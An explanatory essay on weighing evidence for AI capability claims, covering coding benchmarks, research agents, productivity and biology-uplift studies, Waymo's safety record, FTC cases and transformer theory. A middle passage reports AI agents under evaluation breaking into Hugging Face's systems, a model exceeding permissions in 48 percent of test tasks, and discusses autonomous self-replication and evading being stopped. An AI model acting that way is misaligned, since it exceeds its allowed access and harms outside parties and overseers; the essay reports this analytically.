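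Some of the rejected solutions didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. METR stresses that it hasn't found a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one try and got no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review. But the results do show that a score of 60 percent on the benchmark doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60 percent of a project's problems unaided.

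OpenAI found that tests can also reject good work, which would make the gap smaller. METR assumed that maintainers would reject everything the tests rejected. When it checked this on 27 problems, it found a wrongly rejected solution for only one. OpenAI's audit had found faulty tests in at least 16 percent of the benchmark, but the two findings are compatible because a faulty test doesn't reject every good solution.

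No set of tests can decide whether a research paper is worth publishing, so in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had researchers grade papers written by AI agents. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further credits for running experiments. The researchers who had written the original paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agents couldn't look up the answers, which weren't yet public.

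The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like the researchers' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without getting an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly all of these failures when it worked on one of the questions in OpenAI's own harness.

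The main weakness of this design is that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also too few to estimate a success rate. Ordinary peer review is blind, but it is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those accepted.

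Shadow evaluations could include a human baseline, like METR's approval rate for human work. The graders could also assess a paper that another human team had written in six days, without knowing which paper was which. If they rejected that one too, the agents' failure would be better evidence about the deadline or the graders than about AI. Still, the rejections seem fair, given the basic errors and scores as low as 1 and 2 out of 6. The evidence supports the claim that agents can do the engineering for a research project, but not that they can do the research.

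### More code, but not much more software

Agents that can do the engineering should at least help people produce more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, to measure how much more they produced with three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. The study compared each programmer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

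| Measure | With all three kinds of tool, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions for people to use) | 1.3 times |

The same adoption of AI could therefore support an accurate headline about either 180 percent more coding activity or 30 percent more releases. Someone who wants more usable software should care about the number of releases.

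Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, because someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and prepare each release. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the standard formula weights the two equally, 2.8 times as much AI output with the same human effort raises the final output by only 24 percent, and unlimited AI output would raise it by 26 percent.

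The gains shrink further when people have to choose the software. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and we can't tell which from these data. The data also don't cover software that companies write for their own use.

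*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at one company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within twelve months. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as before the target.

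Some of that increase may have had other causes. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. They argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. But developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the exact effect remains uncertain. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, so other companies may well gain less.

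Because the official target was the number of pull requests, developers could have met it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They apparently didn't, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in projects created since 2022, but only by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones. The weaker result in older projects fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in large, mature projects.

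The extra code also had to go through review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Only 21 percent received a written comment from a human reviewer, down from 39 percent. AI reviewers checked 84 percent of pull requests, up from about 19 percent. The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise, so there is no sign of a sudden fall in quality. But this measure would miss defects nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

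### Did AI help novices in the laboratory?

When a capability is dangerous, a safety team mainly needs to know its *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

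Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped, hurt, or made no difference. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The observed rate without AI was much lower, so the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

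After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also succeeded more often at growing cells, by 68.8 to 55.3 percent, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

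This result leaves open whether AI provides uplift, because the interval includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and a doubling. The researchers also chose the analysis after the main result had come in. Hong and colleagues put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 percent. A rough calculation from their interval gives about a 13 percent chance that AI at least doubles the success rate on a typical task. If doubling would make the AI dangerous, a safety team with the 10 percent threshold from the earlier example should still take precautions. A sales team with a 90 percent threshold couldn't advertise any benefit.

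For the core sequence as a whole, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, again with a wide interval. Cubing 1.42 to claim that AI nearly triples the chance of completing the core tasks would also be a mistake, because 1.42 describes a hypothetical new task and people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at others.

Even a precise result would have applied only to the AI models of mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. They were also beginners at using AI for this kind of work. They had four hours of training, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. More skilled users might have got more help from the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

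### What a partial demonstration leaves out

Even the biology trial was realistic only in some respects. A list of the conditions shows how far its results extend:

| Condition | In the trial | Compared with a novice acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | Participants handled real cells and equipment | Realistic |
| Instructions | They received goals, but no methods or teaching | Realistic |
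| Laboratory and materials | The researchers provided both | Easier |
| Order of work | Participants did separate tasks, some of them simplified | Easier |
| Safeguards | The models ran without safety classifiers | Easier than with most public products |

Even if every participant had succeeded, the trial would have shown only that novices can do parts of the work in a laboratory someone else has set up, not that they could do the whole job from scratch. Both groups had the same laboratory and materials, so these simplifications matter less for comparing the groups than for estimating how often a novice would succeed alone.

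Claims about *autonomous replication*, in which an AI system makes working copies of itself without human help, need a similar list. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for it as "speculative", the weakest grade on their scale. They found only two studies, both of systems released by mid-2025, and the results conflict. Their review covers 19 studies of this and other abilities, and none was realistic enough to earn their top rating for how well its results carry over to real use.

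Suppose a laboratory announces that a small model has made a working copy of itself on a second computer. A reader should find out whether researchers supplied the computer and the permission to use it, whether the copy could keep running without them, and whether anyone was trying to stop it. The model's size also matters, because a larger model needs more computing power and is harder to move unnoticed.

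A critic could fairly object that the researchers removed the hardest parts of the task. The researchers could fairly reply that their result still refutes the claim that no AI can do the copying itself, and that other experiments can test the remaining parts. But success on each part separately doesn't show that a system can do the whole task. A system that succeeds half the time at each of four steps will complete all four about 6 percent of the time if the steps are independent. If the steps affect one another, the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent. Only a test from start to finish can measure how often the system completes the whole task, and for this ability such a test may be too dangerous to run outside strict confinement.

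A careful report of the imagined experiment would describe a small model copying itself between two computers that researchers had prepared. "AI can now self-replicate" would suggest that the model had also done the researchers' part of the work.

### What an incident can prove

Incidents sometimes provide the realism that planned tests lack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company outside the test. The researchers had not built the target or made it easy to attack, so the breach is strong evidence for a "shown once" claim, as long as investigators establish which system was responsible and what help it had.

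Like the Bun port, the breach gives no success rate. It also doesn't show how an ordinary product would behave, since an evaluation may use instructions, tools and safeguards different from the product's.

A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety, because people can report only what they notice. If 300 independent runs pass without a detected incident, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the incident rate at about 1 percent if the monitoring catches every incident, and about 2 percent if it catches only half. Uuk and colleagues add that people might never detect the most severe incidents, or might be unable to recover from them, so nobody should wait for one as proof.

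An incident can prompt a test that measures how often a behavior occurs. The breach, for example, led OpenAI to test whether models exceed their permissions. But it would be wrong to report GPT-5.6 Sol's 48 percent on that test as the chance of another breach, because exceeding a permission in a test task can be far less serious than breaking into another company.

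## Judge what a product on sale proves

A company that calls its AI "deployed" may mean that customers can get the product, that they use it, that it does the advertised task, or that the AI, rather than hidden staff, does the task. A product can meet one of these descriptions without meeting the next, and each needs different evidence.

| Fact | Good evidence | Evidence that misleads |
|---|---|---|
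| It is offered | An outsider can get it today, at a known price | Waiting lists and demonstrations by invitation |
| It is used | Counts of returning customers and finished tasks | Sign-ups and free trials |
| It does the advertised task | A success rate on customers' own tasks, with the failures counted | Testimonials and benchmark scores |
| The AI does it | Logs of every step that a person took, and staffing records | Good results, which hidden staff can also produce |

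Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In July 2026, it said anyone could download its app and hail a ride in more than ten cities. It carried nearly 150,000 people in Dallas between February and early August. These facts show that the service is on sale and that people use it, but not how well the cars drive or how much help they get from staff.

### What customers and revenue show

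Revenue is better evidence than sign-ups because customers have paid for the product, but they may be paying much less than it costs to provide. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, says that most people's use of AI is "funded by the investors", according to IBTimes UK's *'Godfather of AI' Says xAI Can't Compete with OpenAI and Anthropic*. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion, so it spent about three dollars for every dollar it took in. Some of that spending was for future products, but customers who like a chatbot today might still drop it if the price rose to cover its costs.

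LeCun, who runs a competing company, also says all these companies are losing money. That seems too sweeping, since IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic was expected to announce an operating profit for the second quarter of 2026.

Revenue can also come from something other than the capability being judged. Google pays about $920 million a month for computing capacity in xAI's data centres, and it would need that capacity just as much if xAI's chatbot were useless.

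Sales are strongest as evidence when customers can easily check what they bought. A taxi passenger knows whether the car reached the right address. But the passenger can't tell whether the car is safer than a human driver, because human drivers in Waymo's cities have about one injury crash every 265,000 miles, and a thousand five-mile rides cover only 5,000. A customer who buys a contract from a legal chatbot is in a worse position, since a flaw in the contract may go unnoticed until there is a dispute.

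### Technology readiness levels

Engineers often rate a technology's maturity using *technology readiness levels*, a scale NASA developed for space equipment. The last column gives examples for a driverless taxi.

| Level | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed the basic principles | Lasers can measure the distance to an obstacle |
| 2 | Someone has worked out an application | A design for a car that steers by laser and camera |
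| 3 | Experiments show that the critical function works | Software finds pedestrians in recorded video |
| 4 | The components work together in a laboratory | The software drives a simulated car |
| 5 | The components work together in a realistic setting | The sensors and software track traffic from a car that a person drives |
| 6 | A prototype works in a realistic setting | A prototype drives itself around a test track |
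| 7 | A prototype works in its operating environment | It drives in a city with a specialist on board |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests | The final version passes its safety review |
| 9 | The finished system has worked in actual operation | The taxis carry the public every day |

Waymo's taxis are at level 9 on ordinary streets in the cities where they have long records. Its system for the Hyundai IONIQ 5 was closer to level 7 in July 2026, when it still drove with a specialist present. Its driving on Dallas freeways was also below level 9 in August, because Waymo had not yet begun fully driverless tests there. A system built for one task can therefore need several ratings, and none of them includes a success rate. A company could run a taxi service for years and claim level 9 even if its cars had more crashes than human drivers have.

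General-purpose models are much harder to rate because the same model can be at different levels for different tasks. Programmers use them every day, which suggests level 9 for routine coding. But when Claude Opus 4.8 had to produce two research papers, it did all the engineering and expert graders still rejected both, which suggests a prototype that doesn't work yet. For a task that nobody has tried, such as diagnosing faults in one hospital's ventilators, the model might be at level 2. A salesperson who tells that hospital the model is "proven technology" is applying its level for coding to an untested task.

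Researchers have adapted the scale to AI in at least two ways. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin et al., 2022) adds a level 0 for early research and lets a project move back down when it runs into problems. This suits AI products, because a company can quickly replace the model inside one. *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) plots readiness against generality, so a system can rate high for a narrow range of tasks and low for a wide one. This comes closer to solving the problem with general-purpose models, but a buyer still needs a rating for the particular task.

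Bouzoukas proposes a five-level ladder that rates the evidence instead of the technology. The levels run from basic laboratory tests through independent audits and monitored field trials to formal certification with continuing review. He is mainly concerned with AI that judges people in areas such as welfare and policing. Vendors often sell these tools based on benchmark scores or polished demonstrations, and the people affected then have to prove that the tools harmed them. Rating the evidence would show when a tool has only this kind of support, whereas a tool in daily use could reach level 9 on NASA's scale without an independent audit.

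### How many miles without a death?

Driverless cars have the best operating record of any AI system that does a dangerous job without constant supervision. For the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated in 2016 how long such a record would have to be. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance of a death in any one mile was F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The rule of three, with miles in place of attempts, gives the distance n that a fleet has to drive without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower:

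(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance without a death. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would need to record about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20 percent. That would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

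By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were still not close to passing RAND's test, which requires 275 million miles with no deaths. Boing Boing (2025) describes a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo and a hit-and-run driver then ran over and killed him. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, which reproduces what appears to be Waymo's report of the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the car slowing with its turn signal on and yielding to a pedestrian.

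Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Waymo did anything wrong, but the death rate for human driving also includes people who died through someone else's mistake. At that rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Tempe were the only death, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 20 percent chance of recording one death or none.

The national death rate isn't quite the right benchmark either. Kalra and Paddock used it because they were considering cars that can drive anywhere, in any weather, and they point out that other cars need other benchmarks. The national rate also includes each death in a two-car crash once, along with the miles of both cars. If one of those cars belongs to a fleet, the fleet's rate includes the same death but only the fleet's own miles, which can make the fleet look up to twice as dangerous as it is. Waymo says it hasn't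 driven far enough for a statistically significant finding about deaths.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 271.3 million miles provide a lot of evidence about them. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on the same kinds of street in five metropolitan areas, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury, or roughly 180 instead of about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about 3 instead of 58. Even if the human figure should be half as high, 3 against 29 would still be a large difference.

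Waymo made these calculations itself, but outsiders can check much of the work because the company has to report its crashes to NHTSA and publishes the data behind the comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, also did its own study of four cities and found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police, according to Safe Home Alabama (2026). This doesn't contradict the 82 percent figure, because the IIHS figure includes crashes in which nobody was hurt.

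Raw crash counts would make Waymo look worse than it is. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that people don't report around half of all crashes, while driverless car companies until recently had to report even a car scraping its underside as it entered a parking lot.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so having newer cars doesn't explain most of the difference. The reinsurance company Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

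The types of crash make the result more believable. There were 15 injury crashes at intersections, 96 percent fewer than the 404 expected, but 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48 percent fewer than the 169 expected. A careful driver can avoid many collisions at an intersection but can't do much about being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the driverless car companies that report to NHTSA. It works without mileage figures, so it can't measure crash rates, but its results point in the same direction as those of studies that do.

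The record has several limits:

- *Roads and weather.* The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities in it get hardly any snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.
- *Time of day.* Crash rates are higher late at night, and the benchmark doesn't adjust for when Waymo's cars drive.
- *Comparison group.* The human drivers include people who were drunk or looking at their phones. The result doesn't show by how much Waymo beats a sober and attentive driver.
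- *Empty cars.* A taxi with nobody in it has nobody inside to injure. This probably explains little of the result, since crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82 percent.
- *Versions.* The total combines years of different software, so it isn't a measurement of the latest release.

The record also covers only Waymo. IIHS notes that other operators publish little or no mileage data and that no national rule requires them to. The record is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, but not that driverless cars in general are safer than people.

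### School buses and remote staff

A low crash rate doesn't prove that a self-driving car obeys traffic law. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arms out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the car's system prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt, so the incident doesn't appear in the injury figures.

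It was one of several such cases. Waymo had issued a software recall over school buses in December 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* (2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. Waymo reported no collisions.

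Driverless cars can also fail by stopping and holding up the people behind them, which a crash rate doesn't measure. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* describes groups of Waymos that sat motionless at intersections during a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

The Austin case also bears on whether the AI does the work. Waymo discloses that it has remote staff, who supply information when a car requests it, and says that an independent audit found the cars autonomous by industry standards. The crash record therefore describes cars with human advisers, and in Austin the adviser made the mistake. To judge how well the software would do alone, we would need to know how often the cars request help and how often the answer changes what they do.

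### Can AI drive?

People who agree about Waymo's record can still disagree about whether AI can drive. On 22 November 2026, two days after Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. NDTV (2026) quotes a user who called LeCun's reply a bad take because "superhuman self driving cars" already carry paying passengers.

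The levels in this argument measure automation, not readiness. A level 4 car drives itself under certain conditions, while a level 5 car can drive itself anywhere and anytime a person could. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that no level 5 car exists yet. Waymo's cars are level 4, so LeCun is right that AI can't drive everywhere, and his critic is right that it already drives well in some places, but neither stated which conditions they meant.

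Both also claim a little too much. "Superhuman" fits the injury record on the streets where Waymo has driven, but Waymo has no such record for a mountain road in a snowstorm. LeCun's teenager is a good example of fast learning, but passing a driving test after 20 hours doesn't show that someone crashes less often than a Waymo. Another user pointed out that the teenager already had 17 years of training.

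### What advertisers must be able to show

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, requires an advertiser to have a *reasonable basis* for an objective claim before making it. This puts the burden of proof on the advertiser, who can break the rule even if the claim later turns out to be true. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have those tests. When an advertisement doesn't promise a particular kind of evidence, the FTC weighs six factors to decide how much evidence is enough.

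Two AI companies, DoNotPay and Workado, settled FTC cases over their claims in 2025. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. Because both companies settled, no court weighed the factors, but it's fairly easy to see how they apply:

| Factor | DoNotPay | Workado |
|---|---|---|
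| Type of claim | The service performs like a human lawyer | A precise accuracy rate |
| Type of product | Legal documents and advice | A text detector |
| Harm if the claim is false | An invalid contract or a lost case | An honest writer accused of cheating |
| Benefit if it is true | Cheap legal help | Quick checks on undisclosed AI text |
| Cost of getting evidence | Paying lawyers to grade a sample | Running the tool on texts of known origin |
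| What experts would expect | A comparison with lawyers' work on each type of document | Tests on every kind of text that customers will check |

The third and fourth factors work much like the costs in the formula for an evidence threshold. In both cases, a false claim could do real harm and good evidence was affordable, so the companies should have had tests.

The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a lawyer. The FTC didn't have to prove that the documents were bad, because DoNotPay's lack of evidence for its claim was enough. The final order, from February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. DoNotPay had paying customers throughout, which again shows that sales prove little when buyers can't judge the product.

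Workado's claim of 98 percent accuracy covered texts its AI detector wasn't built for. According to the FTC, the company had built the model for academic writing, and an independent test on general text found it 53 percent accurate. Suppose a publisher checks 1,000 articles, 100 of them written by AI, and the tool is equally accurate on human and AI writing. It would wrongly flag 18 of the 900 human-written articles at 98 percent accuracy and 423 at 53 percent. The FTC's final order of August 2025 bars Workado from making such accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

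In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. But that case concerned what customers might do with the tool, not whether it worked as advertised, so the requirement of a reasonable basis still stands.

Britain's advertising code similarly requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has also been able to fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first.

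### When people do the work

Companies also make claims about AI to investors, and false claims can be securities fraud. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a shopping app marketed as able to complete purchases on any website with one tap. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI handled these purchases, when in fact contractors in the Philippines entered them by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero.

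If the allegations are true, people used Nate and received their orders, and only the claim that AI did the work was false. Counting users or completed orders would not have revealed this. The claim mattered to investors because software can handle a million more orders at little extra cost, while a call centre has to hire more people.

The standard of proof is much higher in Saniger's case than in the FTC's cases. An advertiser can break the rules by making a claim without evidence, but to convict Saniger, prosecutors have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he deliberately deceived investors about something important.

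A company can mislead investors about its AI even if the AI does part of the work. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission settled a civil case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but the commission found that the vast majority of orders needed human help.

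An investor should ask what an "automation rate" counts. Suppose a purchase takes ten steps, and software does nine of them while a person always enters the payment details. The company could report a 90 percent automation rate even though every purchase still needs a person. The useful figure is the share of purchases completed without anyone stepping in, which an investor can check by reading the logs of a few hundred randomly chosen orders.

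## Judge claims about what is possible in principle or coming soon

An investor can check the logs of an existing shopping app, but claims about a system that doesn't exist yet have to rest on theory or trends. Theory can sometimes show that a task is possible or impossible in principle, and trends can suggest when a system might be able to do it.

### What theorems about transformers prove

A *Turing machine* is a mathematical model of a computer, with a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape to write on. It can compute anything that any known computer can. A system is *Turing complete* if it can imitate every Turing machine. Most language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network, and researchers have proved that transformers are Turing complete under certain assumptions. These proofs don't show that any existing transformer can do everything a mind can do, even if the mind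 is a kind of computer.

*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the first proof: the transformer's numbers have unlimited precision, it receives information about each token's position, and its attention (the mechanism that selects relevant parts of the input) works in a simplified, all-or-nothing way. The first assumption is the least realistic. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares the resources that different proofs require. In one construction, the network stores the machine's whole memory in the digits of its numbers. It would need numbers about eight million bits long to imitate a program that uses a megabyte of memory, while today's models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

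Other proofs need far less precision because the model writes down its intermediate steps (its *chain of thought*). According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine even if its precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Nearly all known results limit transformers without a chain of thought to a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve.

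The result can still be useless if it requires too many steps. Suppose each token imitates one step of a program and a million tokens cost $10. An ordinary computer can run a trillion-step program in minutes. Imitating that program would cost $10 million and, at 100 tokens a second, take more than 300 years. A model with a good harness would write the program and run it instead.

The harness matters in theory too. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) finds that transformers with finite precision can't imitate some Turing machines on inputs of unlimited length. An agent with separate modules for decisions, execution and memory can imitate them, even if its transformer has finite precision. So a claim that a transformer can't compute something may be true even if an AI agent can compute it.

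These theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* reports that random training has zero probability of producing a transformer that imitates such machines with a limited chain of thought. A model can still be very useful without imitating a Turing machine exactly on inputs of every length. Turing completeness is also weak evidence of practical ability, since even a home computer from the 1980s would be Turing complete if it had unlimited storage.

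The theorems are a good answer to the claim that no transformer could ever compute a certain function, whatever its weights and however many steps it took. They don't help much with any other dispute about AI.

### What the brain proves

The human brain is a physical object with general intelligence, and it runs on about 20 watts. General intelligence is therefore physically possible and does not inherently require a power station.

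Extending the argument from brains to computers also requires assuming that a computer can reproduce what a brain does. The physicist Roger Penrose disputes this. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) describes Penrose's proposal that human thought may be a kind of computation that no Turing machine can match. If Penrose is right, engineers might still build a thinking machine, but it wouldn't be a digital computer.

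Even if the premise is true, the brain doesn't show that current methods will work. As the philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote, "possible in principle bakes no bread". Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and a child learns with a body, among people who respond. Training a network on text and then rewarding it for correct answers is quite different. It might produce the same abilities or fall short of them, and the existence of brains is consistent with both outcomes.

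### Five ways to say that AI can't do it

Sceptics also argue from principle. Guerzhoy sorts their arguments about language models into five kinds, which need different answers:

| The sceptic's claim | An example | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| No computer can do the task | Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof | A computer that does it |
| A computer could do it, but only in an absurdly long time | Fodor's argument that people must work out which of countless facts are relevant | A fast method that works on the cases that matter |
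| A fast program exists, but a model can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world | A trained model that has learned it |
| No setting of the model's weights would do it | The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" | A proof that suitable weights exist |
| The task isn't computation at all | The argument that text alone can't teach a system what words mean | Agreement on what would count as doing the task |

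A Turing-completeness theorem directly addresses only the fourth claim. The parrot comparison likens language models to older programs that predicted each word from a fixed number of previous words. Such a program can't add two numbers of arbitrary length, but the theorems show that a transformer can, given enough steps.

Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments are claims about learning, even when they sound like claims about what is computable. This makes them easier to test, since researchers can train a model and see whether it learns. But a failure is evidence only against the model and training they tried.

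### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn from data?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove mathematically that creating human-like or human-level cognition is *intractable*. This means that the time or data required grows so fast with the problem's complexity that the task is infeasible for realistic cases, even though a solution exists. They accept that thinking may be computation, but reject the inference that AGI is therefore inevitable and close.

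They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can collect flawless examples of situations and of how people behave in them, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, within a size limit, that satisfies:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the length n of a situation's description grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

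This is a very low bar. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 5 percent of the time. If n is 1,000 and the required margin over guessing is 1/n, Dr. Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 5.1 percent of the time. The learning method is also allowed to fail on most runs. If even this is infeasible, real companies with messy data and higher ambitions should have no chance.

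The proof works by contradiction:

1. It starts from a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can draw examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and knows that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which.
2. An earlier theorem by Shuichi Hirahara shows that this problem is intractable.
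3. Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were situations and behaviours, run it several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh examples.
4. If the best program beat chance, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts step 2, so no such learning method exists.

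van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a coherent part of one such as language or reasoning.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) locates the error in step 3. The contradiction requires a method that can learn from any examples Perfect-vs-Chance might supply, including ones that look like the output of a cipher. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that can learn from human behaviour, which has a lot of structure, such as chess moves that follow the rules of chess. Even if no method can learn from every possible set of examples, one might still learn from human behaviour. The proof hides this difference by using the same symbol for both kinds of data.

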